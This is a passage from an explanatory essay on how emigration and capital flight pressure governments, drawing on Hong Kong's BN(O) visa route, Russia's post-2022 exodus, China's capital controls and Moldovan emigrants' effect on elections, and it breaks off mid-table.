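The EU's Pact on Migration and Asylum, a set of laws that has applied since 12 June 2026, covers people who reach Europe. Officials have up to seven days to screen those who arrive without permission. They must then use a fast border procedure, normally lasting no more than 12 weeks, for several groups, including applicants from countries whose citizens win protection in 20% of cases or fewer. Eritreans usually succeed far more often than that. The pact therefore preserves the right to claim asylum but does little to help people reach a border where they can claim it.

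European governments also pay transit states to hold migrants back. More than 850,000 people crossed by sea from Turkey to Greece in 2015. The following March, Turkey agreed to stop the boats and take people back, and the EU promised up to €6 billion to support refugees in Turkey. About 30,000 people crossed in 2017, although border closures further north had also made the journey less attractive. In 2024 the EU offered Egypt €7.4 billion, mostly in loans, in a package that included money for migration control. Such deals can help finance one entrenched regime so that it will block people fleeing another. They also allow the transit government to threaten Europe, as Turkey did in 2020 when it announced that it would no longer stop migrants heading there.

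### How closed destinations weaken the threat to leave

East Germans could count on West German citizenship, but most people who think of emigrating have to guess whether any country will take them. Clark and colleagues' game can include this uncertainty. Suppose life abroad is worth 0.7 more to a citizen than submitting, and trying to leave costs 0.2 even if it fails, because the state punishes applicants. If p is the chance that another country will admit the citizen, the value of trying to leave is

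E = 0.7p − 0.2

When admission is certain, E is 0.5 and, with the other numbers used earlier, the state gives in to a complaint. If the chance of admission, p, is 25%, E falls just below zero and the state can ignore the citizen. The threat to leave stops working once p drops below about 29%, even if the state has built no wall.

Reducing admissions somewhat can make complaining worthwhile for people who would otherwise have found leaving so attractive that they went without complaint. But when people already have almost no chance of a visa, further restrictions only weaken a threat to leave that was weak to begin with.

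Nineteenth-century Sweden provides some evidence that an open destination can strengthen the people who stay. A 2019 Cato Institute review of emigration research describes a study by Mounir Karadja and Erik Prawitz, who used harsh winters and distance from a port to isolate the effect of emigration. A 10% rise in emigration increased voter turnout by 0.8% and membership of labour organisations by 2.3%. Workers who could leave for America had more bargaining power against local elites. The same review cites a study of Italy after the 2008 financial crisis in which emigration slowed political change. In both countries, the people who stayed could press their demands through elections and legal unions, so an entrenched regime might react differently.

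### The case for limiting entry

Governments restrict immigration for reasons that many voters consider legitimate, such as pressure on housing and public services, competition for jobs, security, and the wish to decide who joins their political community. A government that ignores those voters may lose office to a party that admits fewer people. Employers who need workers have often pressed governments to admit more, but that pressure may weaken if AI reduces the demand for migrant labour.

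Voters raised similar concerns in the 1930s. Many Americans feared that refugees would take jobs during the Depression, and polls in 1938 and 1939 found a majority against taking in Jews from Germany. Antisemitism also contributed. Public opposition helps explain why politicians kept the quotas, but the consequences of keeping them show why public opinion cannot settle how much a country owes to people in mortal danger. Still, a state obliged to admit people fleeing murder would not have to admit everyone who dislikes their government.

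One compromise is for a country to admit people leaving a particular regime. During the Hong Kong protests of 2019, the Cato Institute proposed that the United States offer asylum to any Hongkonger who wanted it. It recognised that this might draw people away from the protests, but thought it might also embolden protesters, since they would have somewhere to go if the protests failed.

### Hong Kong's visa route to Britain

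Britain opened such a route in January 2021, after Beijing had imposed a national security law on Hong Kong. It was based on British National (Overseas) status, or BN(O), which Hong Kong residents could obtain before Britain handed the territory to China in 1997. The status had not previously given them the right to live in Britain. Under the new visa, holders and their close relatives could work or study there and apply to settle permanently after five years. They did not need a job offer or proof of persecution, but they had to pay visa and health charges and generally could not claim welfare benefits.

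The British government estimated that 5.4 million of Hong Kong's 7.5 million people were eligible, and expected between 258,000 and 322,400 to come within five years. By March 2025, after a little over four years, about 163,000 had arrived, or 3% of those eligible. Offering entry to most of a population therefore need not produce an exodus on the East German scale, at least when people have to pay their own way and life at home remains prosperous.

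The route let many people leave, but it did not lead to concessions for those who stayed. China stopped recognising the BN(O) passport, and many emigrants then could not withdraw their Hong Kong pension savings early. The authorities prosecuted 47 opposition figures in a single case, restricted elections to approved candidates and passed a second security law in 2024. It is hard to say whether the visa would have emboldened protesters, because the first security law and pandemic restrictions had already largely ended mass demonstrations.

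Hong Kong could also replace many of the people it lost. By the end of 2024, its visa schemes for skilled workers had brought in about 180,000 people, mostly from mainland China. A newcomer may not immediately replace an experienced nurse or teacher, but a government that can recruit from a country of 1.4 billion people has less reason to make concessions to those who threaten to leave.

The British route at first missed many of the people most at risk. Protesters born after the 1997 handover could not hold BN(O) status, and those over 18 could generally apply only as part of a parent's household. In November 2022 Britain let adults born after the handover apply on their own if they had a parent with BN(O) status.

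## Russia since 2022: the loss of skilled people

Hong Kong could replace many of its emigrants with skilled workers from mainland China. Russia had no similar source of replacements when programmers, academics and other professionals began leaving after it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Their departure is therefore a good test of whether losing skilled people can make an entrenched regime change course.

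### How many people left

The first wave of departures came within weeks of the invasion. The second began on 21 September 2022, when President Vladimir Putin announced a partial mobilisation of 300,000 men. Russia has not published the number of emigrants. The border service of the FSB, the state security agency, counts crossings, so a person who goes abroad three times appears in its figures three times.

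That makes reports of a new exodus in 2026 hard to judge. From July to September, amid rumours of another mobilisation, Russians made more than 1.1 million trips to Armenia, Georgia and Serbia, the most in 17 years, according to Novinky's *Cestují, nebo prchají?* (2026). But tourist trips to all countries also rose by 13.7% in the first nine months of the year, according to Interfax's *Россияне в 2026 году выезжали за границу с туристическими целями на 14%* (2026). In Armenia, Russian arrivals exceeded departures by only 7,000 between January and May (RFE/RL, 2026). Litvinova (2026), in *Russians are still fleeing abroad, citing fears of a new mobilization*, found nothing on the scale of 2022, but spoke to people who had left to avoid the draft and to an aid group that received nearly eight times as many enquiries in August as in May.

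The demographers Yulia Florinskaya and Alexey Raksha estimated that between 400,000 and 800,000 people emigrated from Russia in 2022, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russians beat 5 year record for departing to Central Asia* (2023). The German Marshall Fund's *Russia’s Recent Emigrants* (2025) puts the total since the invasion at around 1 million and adds that a large majority had not returned.

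The most careful count found that at least 650,000 people were still abroad in July 2024. For this study, *Russia's 650,000 wartime emigres*, written for the independent Russian business outlet The Bell, Kasyanchuk and Prokopenko contacted almost 70 countries and combined published data with answers from migration and statistics agencies. The true number is probably higher, because the United Arab Emirates, Thailand and several other popular destinations did not reply, and most national figures leave out people living on tourist visas. The count also includes some people who obtained residence permits and then went home, but this error is smaller. If 1 million people left and at least 650,000 were still abroad, no more than about 35% had returned.

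Armenia had the most, with 110,000, followed by Kazakhstan and Israel with about 80,000 each, Georgia with 74,000, the United States with 48,000 and Germany with 36,000. These figures go out of date quickly. Mironenko's *Are Russia’s war emigrants heading home?* describes a survey by the research project OutRush of 8,500 emigrants in more than 100 countries. By summer 2024, 58% of those who had settled in Georgia and 47% of those in Armenia had left, many for third countries. The number of Russians with residence permits in the European Union rose by about 105,000 between the end of 2021 and the end of 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *В Евросоюз после начала войны переехали более 100 000 россиян* (2026).

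About 80% of the emigrants surveyed had a university education, and most were between 20 and 40. In the OutRush sample, 43% worked in tech and another 21% in the arts, science, education or the media. These surveys may overrepresent educated and politically engaged people, because nobody has a list of emigrants to sample from at random. *New Russian Migrants in Armenia and Georgia* (Barsukova and Denisova-Schmidt, 2026) reports that many emigrants interviewed in the two capitals had moved for reasons unrelated to politics.

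### How many went back

Estimates of the share of emigrants who returned vary enormously. Meduza's *Less sadness more frustration* (2025) adds a figure from RANEPA, a Russian state academy, to those that Kasyanchuk, Prokopenko and Mironenko discuss.

| Who gave the figure | Basis | Share returned |
|---|---|---|
| Russia's communications minister, May 2022 | Location of SIM cards | 80% of those who left straight after the invasion |
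| Putin, summer 2023 | "Conservative estimates" | Half |
| Finion, a Moscow relocation firm, 2024 | The firm's own data | 40–45% of those who left in 2022 |
| RANEPA | Its own study | 10% of those who left after the invasion |
| OutRush | Survey of emigrants | 8% between summer 2023 and summer 2024 |

Some of these figures may be compatible. Many people who left in a panic in March 2022 may have come home within weeks, and a survey of people still abroad a year later would miss them. The OutRush rate is also annual. If 8% of emigrants returned every year, about 22% would be back after three years. However, the OutRush researchers think roughly as many people leave each year as return, which would keep the total abroad fairly steady. The Finion figure is the weakest guide to emigrants in general, because few people except the affluent use relocation firms.

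### Tracking software developers

In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Johannes Wachs (2022) counted skilled emigrants without surveying them, using profiles on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. He started with 15,543 active users whose profiles placed them in Russia in February 2021, and checked the same profiles in June and November 2022. To estimate how many would have moved anyway, he did the same for developers in ten other countries in the region, including Poland and Romania.

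| Profile in November 2022 | Russia | Comparison countries |
|---|---|---|
| Lists a new country | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Lists no usable location | 13.2% | 2.4% |
| Deleted | 3.5% | 2.5% |

Compared with the other countries, an extra 8% of Russian developers listed a new country. If all the extra people who hid their location or deleted their profile had also left, the excess would be 20%. It is unlikely that they all left, because a freelancer in Moscow, for example, might hide his location to keep foreign clients. Others may have stayed and falsely listed a foreign city. The Russian government's estimate, that up to 10% of IT specialists had left by December 2022, is near the bottom of the 8% to 20% range.

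The developers who left had been more productive than those who stayed. They made up 11% of the group but had written 14% of its code and accounted for a fifth of its collaborations with other countries. Wachs also asked whether they had held the Russian programming community together. He linked people who had worked on the same project and measured how fragmented the network became without the emigrants:

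H = −(1/log N) × Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here N is the number of developers and pᵢ is the share of them in the i-th connected group. H is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 1 when nobody has any connections. If five developers form a chain and one at the end leaves, the other four are still connected and H is 0. If the one in the middle leaves instead, two separate pairs remain and H is 0.5. Wachs compared removing the actual emigrants from the Russian network with removing the same number of people at random, which he repeated 1,000 times. Removing the emigrants broke up the network far more.

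Two-thirds of the developers' recorded moves had happened by June 2022, before the mobilisation. But the first check covers all moves since February 2021, so some of those developers may have left before the war.

Researchers can track scientists in a similar way, through the institutional addresses on their papers. *Brain Drain and Brain Gain in Russia* (2020) used this method to cover 1996 to 2020, with data from Scopus, a database of academic publications. The earlier studies it reviews disagree. One found that a large university in the Urals lost the most researchers in the 1990s and early 2000s, while a study of mathematicians described "brain circulation" instead. Addresses are slow to show a wartime exodus, because a paper may appear a year or more after its author has moved.

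### What the departures cost the state

If all 650,000 emigrants had been working, they would have made up about 0.85% of Russia's workforce. If each had also produced twice as much as the average Russian worker, their departure would have reduced Russia's output by about 1.7%. The economy grew by roughly twice that in 2023 alone, largely because of military spending. Some emigrants also kept working for Russian companies for a while. Of those surveyed, 43% had worked for one before leaving, and 17% still did in September 2022.

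Russia has a serious labour shortage, but emigration is only one cause. The labour economist Rostislav Kapelyushnikov dates the shortage to the pandemic and thinks the war and the departures made it worse. The number of Russians aged 20 to 39 will also fall by about 13 million between 2012 and 2032, twenty times the number of emigrants that Kasyanchuk and Prokopenko counted. By mid-2024 the scarcity of workers was pushing up wages and contributing to inflation of about 9%. People who stayed could earn more because others had left, even though the government had not decided to treat them better.

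The effect on military technology is harder to measure, because arms makers keep their staffing secret. GitHub users mostly write civilian software, so Wachs's results are weak evidence about missile design. Russian law still allows the state to stop people with access to secrets from going abroad, usually for up to five years. The engineers the arms industry most needed were therefore among those least able to leave, and Russia expanded its production of drones and missiles during the war.

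### The scientists Germany lost in the 1930s

The damage from losing skilled people can take decades to appear. In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish and politically unwelcome scholars from the universities, which soon lost roughly one in seven of their physicists, chemists and mathematicians. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated.

The economist Fabian Waldinger compared departments that lost many scientists with those that lost few, and did the same for damage from Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientists reduced a department's research output by 0.2 standard deviations, an effect that lasted until 1980, while losing 10% of its buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and those departments recovered. Wachs cites this research as a reason to expect lasting harm in Russia.

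Other countries gained from the dismissals. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger found that American patenting rose by 31% in the research fields of émigré chemists, compared with the fields of other German chemists. This comparison keeps general growth in American chemistry out of the figure. Refugee physicists also helped Germany's enemies build the atomic bomb.

Russia's losses may be easier to reverse than Germany's, since most emigrants were not dismissed and could return. But the German case also shows that such losses may not trouble a ruler much at the time. Germany rearmed and fought a world war without the scientists it had expelled, and its universities suffered much of the damage after the regime had gone. A government trying to win a war in the next few years has little reason to consider how much research the country will produce in twenty years.

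### Why Russia left the border open

In March 2022 Putin called the departures a "natural and necessary cleansing of society", according to The Moscow Times (2023). Viktor Sobolev, a member of parliament, said of the new departures of 2026, "Let them leave." Both men treated emigration as a way to reduce discontent at home.

The government was more concerned about departures in September 2022. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Sources FSB reports 260000 men left Russia wants to close borders* (2022) reports that officials began discussing whether to close the border to men of military age on the day of the mobilisation. The FSB reportedly told them that 261,000 men had left in four days, though the newspaper's source in the presidential administration doubted that the agency could count so fast. The government kept the border open to most men.

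Kasyanchuk and Prokopenko suggest that the Kremlin thought Soviet and East German exit controls had done more harm than good, and that it expected Western countries to admit few Russians. This is an informed guess, since no minutes like those of Brezhnev's Politburo are available. A Meduza survey (2026) gives some support to the suggestion about Western countries. Most respondents still in Russia wanted to emigrate, but half of those hoping to go rated their chances of leaving within a year at two out of ten or lower. The respondents were readers of Meduza, an independent outlet banned in Russia, so they do not represent Russians in general.

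The government offered concessions to people it wanted to keep. From March 2022 it exempted IT companies from profit tax and gave their employees subsidised mortgages and, if they were young enough, deferment from conscription. The September mobilisation spared workers in the arms industry, and the defence ministry soon exempted many IT, telecoms and bank employees. These exemptions gave key technicians less reason to flee, but a policy of letting opponents leave while keeping skilled workers works badly when a valued programmer also opposes the war. The share of developers listing a new country rose from 7.4% in June to 11.1% in November despite the incentives, and might have risen further without them.

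### Could Russia gain from losing people?

Some economists argue that emigration can leave a country with more skilled people than it would otherwise have, an effect they call brain gain. A degree is worth more if it might lead to a job abroad, so more people study, and many of them stay. Suppose 20 out of every 100 young people would get a degree if nobody could leave, and the prospect of emigrating raises this to 30. If a fifth of the graduates leave, 24 remain, but if two-fifths leave, only 18 do.

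Wachs thinks such gains are unlikely when war or crisis pushes people out. Fiji is a counterexample. After two coups in 1987, Fijians of Indian descent emigrated in large numbers, often to Australia and New Zealand, which selected immigrants by their qualifications. The economists Satish Chand and Michael Clemens found that those still in Fiji invested so much more in higher education that the number of graduates there rose despite the departures.

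Enrolment has less room to rise in Russia, because a majority of working-age adults already have some education beyond school. Western countries are also harder for Russians to enter than Australia was for qualified Fijians. Even if enrolment rose, the reason would be unclear, since studying can postpone military service. A 23-year-old woman told Litvinova that she and her husband had left partly because his deferment would end with his master's degree.

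Emigrants can also benefit their country by sending back money and knowledge, or by returning with new skills. But by summer 2023 only 13% of emigrants surveyed still worked for Russian firms, and only 54% of the OutRush sample said there were any circumstances, including the fall of Putin's regime, in which they would consider returning.

### Did the departures change policy?

The benefits for IT workers are the government's clearest response to the emigration, and resemble Mexico's favourable treatment of people with portable skills before 1929. Putin also softened his language, and by June 2023 he was describing Russians abroad as a link with the rest of the world. But the government did not end the war or relax its repression. In August 2026 the Supreme Court removed Yabloko, the only party openly opposing the war, from the parliamentary ballot.

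Fear of another exodus may have discouraged a second mobilisation. Kasyanchuk and Prokopenko note that the queues at the Georgian border in 2022 undermined the image of a nation united behind the war. By early November 2026 Russia had not announced another call-up on the scale of 2022. It had relied heavily on volunteers attracted by large payments, however, and that alone may explain why there was no second mobilisation. According to Meduza's *Putin dismisses talk of another mobilization as ‘nonsense.’* (2026), there was no urgent military need to call up several hundred thousand more men.

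The same article describes laws passed since 2022 that close the loopholes people used to avoid the last mobilisation. The state can also now use an electronic conscription register to bar a man from leaving the country once it has summoned him. The government may have learned mainly how to prevent another exodus like that of 2022.

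## China in 2015 and 2016: money leaving and capital controls

Capital flight can affect a ruler within weeks, because moving money out takes only an account abroad, while emigrating takes a visa, a job and somewhere to live. China's foreign-exchange reserves, the largest in the world, fell by about a quarter between mid-2014 and the end of 2016 as companies and savers moved wealth out. According to an argument much older than modern banking, this should have pushed the government to treat those companies and savers better.

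### Why movable wealth should restrain a ruler

When Montesquieu praised the bill of exchange, he was thinking of medieval kings who had robbed and tortured Jewish merchants for their money. He thought that once such wealth was out of reach, princes would have to govern more prudently. But the philosopher Céline Spector notes that, in his view, commerce could keep a moderate state from becoming despotic but could not make a despotic state moderate. His example was Russia, whose laws were incompatible with the currency dealing that trade required.

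Steuart, in *An Inquiry into the Principles of Political Economy* (1767), described how arbitrary taxation defeats itself. Sudden and unequal levies lead people to hide their wealth. The ruler then taxes land instead, which its owners cannot hide, and makes enemies of the landlords. A ruler who lives off industry is so entangled in the economy that every breach of its rules "runs him into new difficulties". Steuart limited his claim to governments that ruled by general laws.

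The political scientists Bates and Lien (1985), in *A note on taxation, development, and representative government*, modeled this idea as bargaining. Suppose merchants hold wealth of 100. At a tax rate of 20%, they keep it all in the country and the ruler collects 20. At 50%, they move 70 abroad and he collects only 15. If they agree to pay 30% in return for his dropping a policy they dislike, they keep their wealth in the country and he collects 30. Landowners with the same wealth, who cannot move it, would pay 50 at the 50% rate and gain no influence over policy. Bates and Lien therefore expected control over policy to go to groups that could move their wealth, rather than to taxpayers in general.

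In *Democracy and Redistribution* (2003), Carles Boix argued that the rich have less to fear from democracy when their wealth is mobile, because voters can take less of it. Suppose repression costs a wealthy elite 20% of its income. If voters could tax land at 40%, landowners would rather pay for repression. If voters could tax financial wealth at only 10% before it left the country, its owners would do better to accept democracy. In this account, mobile capital restrains future voters more than the present ruler.

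### How much left, and how much of it was flight

The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2015) put China's net private outflow at around $450 billion between early 2014 and mid-2015. In August 2015 the Chinese central bank loosened its control of the exchange rate, and the yuan fell. People who expected it to fall further hurried to buy dollars. According to Macroscan's *Capital Flight*, the price of a dollar rose from 6.11 yuan that August to 6.95 in January 2017, so the yuan lost about 12% of its value.

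Business Insider's *Not even the darkest minds imagined it would be this bad* reports that China's foreign reserves fell by $513 billion in 2015, the first annual fall since 1992. Bloomberg Intelligence, cited in the NZ Herald, estimated the year's total outflow at $1 trillion. The outflow could exceed the fall in reserves because exports were bringing in new dollars while the central bank sold dollars it already held.

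Much of this money left because Chinese firms were paying off dollar debts, not because people were fleeing the government. *Dollars and renminbi flowed out of China* (2016), from the Bank for International Settlements, found that these repayments explained the outflow better than investors selling Chinese assets. A firm that owed $10 million needed 61.1 million yuan to repay it at the old exchange rate and 69.5 million at the new one, so it had good reason to pay early even if it trusted the Communist Party.

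Some of the roughly $450 billion of reserves that China lost in 2016 also stayed in state hands. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's 2016 Reserve Loss Is More Manageable Than It Seems*, the economist Brad Setser writes that state banks and other regulated institutions added more than $170 billion of foreign assets that year, and that state banks lent another $110 billion abroad. On his broadest measure, the state as a whole sold only $150 billion.

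### The routes out, and how the government closed them

| Route | How it worked | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Over-invoiced imports | An importer overpaid a foreign partner, who kept the difference for him abroad | Told banks to check trade documents more closely |
| Foreign acquisitions | A company bought a hotel, studio or football club abroad | Vetted transfers of $5 million or more from November 2016, down from $50 million |
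| Hong Kong insurance | A visitor bought an investment policy with a mainland bank card, then cashed it in or borrowed against it | Limited card payments to $5,000 each in February 2016; the card network barred such policies that October |
| The personal quota | Each person could buy $50,000 of foreign currency a year, and families pooled their quotas | From January 2017, made buyers pledge not to spend it on foreign property, securities or investment insurance |

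Over-invoicing may have been the largest illegal route. Deutsche Bank's economists, whom the NZ Herald also cites, found that Chinese banks recorded $2.2 trillion of payments for imported goods in 2015, while customs recorded only $1.7 trillion of imports. The $500 billion gap probably overstates capital flight. CaixaBank Research notes that over-invoicing appears in the errors and omissions of the balance of payments, and BOFIT (2016), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, put that item at about $190 billion. Hidden inflows could account for some of the difference between the two figures, but payments made before the goods arrived probably account for part of it too.

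Foreign acquisitions were also large. Setser puts direct investment abroad at more than $200 billion in 2016, mostly by state-owned or state-connected firms. Hong Kong insurance got a lot of attention relative to its size. Mainland visitors paid about US$9 billion in premiums for new policies there in 2016.

The personal quota was potentially the most dangerous route out of China because it was legal. If 60 million people, about 4% of the population, had used their full quota in the same year, they would have bought $3 trillion, roughly all the reserves China had left. Brokers have since made a business of using other people's quotas. Bloomberg (2026) describes a man who recruited 102 people in 2020 to send about $5 million abroad, or $49,000 each. Underground banks avoid the quota altogether. A client might pay yuan to a broker in Shanghai, whose partner pays out pounds in London, so no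 money crosses the border. Britain's National Crime Agency says such networks often settle their accounts with the proceeds of crime.

The early controls did not stop money from leaving. Daily Sabah's *China expected to see $538B capital exodus in 2016* (2016) reports that outflows had slowed by March 2016. But Daily Sabah's *Investors dodge China's punctured outflow curbs* (2016) reports that they doubled to more than $200 billion in the third quarter, even though the government had frozen or restricted its main schemes for wealthy people to invest abroad. The tighter rules of that winter worked better. Reserves dipped just below $3 trillion in January 2017 and then began to recover, and non-financial investment abroad fell by 29% that year.

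A steadier yuan against the dollar and higher yuan interest rates also helped the controls work. Setser thinks they worked so suddenly because much of the outflow came from state-owned banks and companies, which the government could order to stop. If he is right, 2017 is weaker evidence of how well a state can keep millions of people from moving their savings abroad.

### Did the outflow win investors any protection?

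A government cannot fix its exchange rate, set its own interest rates and let money move freely all at once. If it cuts interest rates, savers buy dollars, and it must either sell reserves or let the currency fall. China could have raised interest rates to keep savers' money in the country, but that would have hurt its heavily indebted companies. It restricted the movement of money instead. In terms of Clark and colleagues' game, this reduced E, the value of leaving, as East Germany's wall had.

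In November 2016, while officials were tightening capital controls, the Communist Party and the government published a policy on property rights that promised private owners equal protection and a review of wrongful convictions. In 2018 the Supreme People's Court acquitted Zhang Wenzhong, a supermarket founder who had spent years in prison. It is unclear whether the outflow of money prompted the policy, and no independent court could make the party keep to it.

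Other business people learned that foreign assets did not protect an owner the state could detain. The financier Xiao Jianhua vanished from a Hong Kong hotel in January 2017 and reappeared in mainland custody. In 2018 the government took over Anbang, the insurer that had bought New York's Waldorf Astoria hotel, and a court sentenced its chairman to 18 years for fraud. Both men may have been guilty, but neither could bargain for a fair trial by threatening to move money.

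Chinese savers had to sign a pledge at the bank, but the government offered better terms to foreigners who had not yet invested. In January 2017 it promised to open more industries to them and treat them like domestic firms, and that summer it gave them easier access to Chinese bonds. This is roughly what Bates and Lien would predict, since these investors could still keep their money elsewhere, while the savers' money was already in China.

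### When the ruler's friends use the same exit

Rulers often own movable wealth themselves, although the classic argument assumes that it belongs to other people. The Panama Papers, a leak of offshore company records published in April 2016, linked relatives of at least eight current or former members of China's highest party committee to offshore companies. Owning such a company is not a crime, but a leadership whose families hold wealth abroad has a reason to let insiders keep moving money out. Discretionary controls suit that purpose well, because an official who approves transfers one by one can favour his allies.

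*Complex Systems of Secrecy* (2023), which uses leaked records to map the networks linking rich clients to their wealth managers, cites an estimate that Russian elites hold 60% of their wealth offshore, against a global average of 10%. *Institutional Quality and the Wealth of Autocrats* (2021) found that the richest autocrats tend to come to power where political institutions are weakest. It measured institutions when each autocrat took office, so the finding suggests that some were already wealthy and sought power to protect what they had, rather than getting rich by looting as rulers.

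Gulnaz Sharafutdinova and Karen Dawisha argued in 2017 that access to foreign courts and banks removed the Russian elite's reason to build reliable institutions at home. Suppose an owner has 100 and a 20% risk of losing it to seizure, and that campaigning for better courts would cost her 5 and reduce the risk to 5%. If all her money is in Russia, the campaign reduces her expected loss by 15, so it is worth the cost. If she keeps 80 in London, it reduces her expected loss by only 3, so she doesn't campaign. Similarly, the parents in Hirschman's example stopped pressing for better public schools once they had moved their children to private ones.

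The evidence for this is mostly circumstantial. Bad courts also drive money abroad, so a high offshore share could be more a result of weak institutions than a cause. However, *The political economy of big data leaks* (2022) cites work by George Derpanopoulos on how global elites own offshore assets jointly. This can limit a dictator's freedom to interfere with property, since he may hesitate to take it from someone whose partners include his own friends.

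### Russian fortunes after the sanctions of 2022

If rich Russians didn't care about their own courts because they had easy access to foreign banks, losing that access should have made them care about those courts. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Western governments froze the assets of many of the richest, and banks closed the accounts of others. Some returned to Russia, including Mikhail Fridman, a banker who had lived in London for years and moved back to Moscow in October 2023. Many companies moved their legal headquarters from Cyprus and the Netherlands to special zones in Russia.

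Net private outflows from Russia exceeded $200 billion in 2022, according to its central bank, partly because exporters left their earnings abroad. The United Arab Emirates and Turkey still welcomed Russian wealth.

Owners with assets in Russia began to ask for legal protection. The main business lobby wanted a time limit on lawsuits over the privatisations of the 1990s, and Putin said he planned no general reversal of them, but prosecutors kept seizing companies. The Moscow law firm NSP valued the assets taken in the three years to mid-2025 at about $50 billion. They included Domodedovo, one of Moscow's main airports, which a court confiscated partly because its owners had residence rights abroad. Sanctions may have given rich Russians a stronger interest in the rule of law, but also removed their ability to threaten to leave, which might have helped them get it.

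### China's controls in 2026

China lost more money in 2025 than in 2015. The Institute of International Finance, an association of financial firms, estimates that a record $807 billion left, according to Bloomberg, while *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) cites an estimate of about $1 trillion. This time the outflow caused no currency crisis, because China's trade surplus exceeded $1 trillion. *When and how will China ease capital controls?* (Lau, 2026) puts China's foreign reserves at $3.4 trillion. *PBoC to tighten FX rules amid yuan gains* (Thomson, 2026) reports that in November, while the yuan was rising, the central bank raised the share of foreign-currency deposits that banks must hold in reserve, which leaves them fewer dollars to sell.

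So the government no longer needs strict controls to defend the currency, yet it has kept the $50,000 quota and added to the rules:

- Regulators fined three Hong Kong brokers more than $330 million for giving mainland investors unauthorised access to foreign shares.
- On 1 July China's first administrative regulation on outbound investment took effect, according to the state-run China Daily's *Optimized outflow rules take effect* (2026).
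- In late July the government gave people until 22 October to declare income from offshore trusts, and taxed it at 20%.
- In October planners told companies to report foreign demands that they hand over technology or sell stakes, as China Economic Review's *China tightens rules on outbound capital* (2026) describes.

Lau, an economist in Hong Kong, denies that the fines were meant to discourage investing abroad. The brokers' customers were not punished, have two years to sell, and can still invest through approved schemes. Ma (2026) reports in *China’s policy blitz at Lujiazui Forum* that regulators granted new quotas for such investment in June. Lau's reading is plausible, but an approved scheme lets the state see where the money goes and close the route later. Beijing's refusal to let Meta buy the AI start-up Manus, which had moved to Singapore, suggests that it wants the same control over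 firms.

The trust tax goes furthest because it applies to wealth that has already left China. Montesquieu's merchants were safe because the prince could not see what they owned, but since 2018 many foreign governments have automatically sent China details of accounts held by its tax residents. AsiaOne's *China's super-rich scramble to exit offshore trusts, raise cash as taxman knocks* (2026) reports that officials are also using a list compiled from published wealth rankings and company filings. Offshore wealth is about $1.7 trillion, so even a modest tax could raise a lot for a government short of revenue.

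Some cities have made a small concession to the rich and will negotiate over when they pay. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore whom Prior quotes, warns that the new controls could accelerate capital flight. A few people have already changed nationality, and one insurance agent in Hong Kong told Reuters she was giving up her mainland residency to keep her husband's money out of Beijing's reach.

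## Moldova: votes, money and ideas sent home by emigrants

A state can still tax wealth that has left the country, as China does with offshore trusts. Emigrants can also still influence the country they left, by voting in its elections, sending money to relatives, or telling them how other countries are run. Moldovan emigrants have done all three on a large scale. Moldova, a former Soviet republic between Romania and Ukraine, has about 2.5 million residents, and its foreign ministry estimated in 2021 that another 1.1 to 1.25 million citizens lived abroad.

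Moldova has held competitive elections since the 1990s, and governments that lost them have left office, so it is not an entrenched regime. Its emigrants could therefore help remove a government by influencing how people voted, which emigrants from a closed dictatorship cannot do.

### How emigrants changed votes in the places they left

Hardly anyone emigrated from Moldova until the Russian financial crisis of 1998 wrecked the Moldovan economy. By 2009, more than 300,000 of Moldova's 3.6 million people had left. About 40% went to Western Europe and 60% east, mostly to Russia. *The Effect of Labor Migration on the Diffusion of Democracy* (Barsbai, Rapoport and colleagues, 2017) uses this split to test whether emigrants pass on political ideas. If they do, villages with emigrants in the West should have turned against the ruling Communist Party, while villages with emigrants in Russia should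 not have.

One problem is that villages that already leaned towards the West may have sent more people there. But most emigrants went where earlier ones from their village could find them work, so small differences among the first emigrants had large effects on where later ones went. Some of the first had Romanian ancestry, which could get them a Romanian passport, or had traded across the border and met Romanians who worked in Western Europe. Russian-speaking villages had contacts in Russia.

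The researchers compared 848 communities, setting each against others in the same small district. They adjusted for ethnicity, distance from the Romanian border, and votes in 1994 and 1998, before the emigration began. They also used satellite images of night-time lighting to adjust for how badly the local economy had suffered. For the election of July 2009, their main result was roughly

change in Communist vote share = −0.6 × W + 0.4 × R

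W is the percentage of a community's people who had gone to the West by 2004, and R is the percentage who had gone to Russia or another eastern country. Suppose the Communists would have won 45% of the vote in a village without emigrants. If 10% of its people had gone west, the formula predicts 39%. If those emigrants had gone to Russia instead, it predicts 49%.

The effect of westward emigration came almost entirely from emigrants in the most democratic countries. Each percentage point of emigration to those countries reduced the Communist vote by 1.3 points, compared with a statistically insignificant 0.3 for less democratic countries such as Italy. The two groups of emigrants had similar education and sent home similar amounts of money, so money probably does not explain the difference.

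Emigration had no clear effect on voting in 2001 or 2005. An effect appeared in the national results in 2009, after calls from abroad had become cheaper and more than tripled in volume. One woman in Italy told the researchers that she had phoned her family and neighbours before the election to warn them against Communist campaigners who handed out vodka and sacks of potatoes.

Something else might have turned the same villages against the Communists after 2005. For instance, Romania joined the European Union in 2007, which made Romanian passports more valuable and may have made closer ties with Europe more attractive. But that should also have mattered in villages with many emigrants in Italy, where the effect was weak.

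An exit poll of 7,344 voters in November 2010 also suggests that emigrants influenced the people they left behind. Voters with a relative in the West were eight percentage points less likely to choose the Communists, while having a relative in the East made no difference. Even among voters with no family abroad, Communist support was lower where more of their neighbours had gone west.

In these villages, what emigrants to the West told people at home lowered the Communists' vote share by more than the emigrants' absence raised it. Their absence raised it, the effect of Gest's democratic drain, because they were young and educated and few of them would have voted Communist. Barsbai and colleagues estimate that without any westward emigration the Communists would have won about two percentage points more in July 2009 but still fallen one seat short of keeping power. If everyone who went west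 had gone east instead, the Communists would have won 51 of the 101 seats and stayed in office.

### Voting from abroad

Only 17,544 emigrants voted in July 2009, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. Since then, emigrants have become a large part of the electorate. The figures below come from Lyubarev's *Elections in Moldova*, which gives pro-European votes as a share of all ballots cast, including spoiled ones.

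| Vote | Voters abroad | Share of all voters | Pro-European vote at home | Pro-European vote abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
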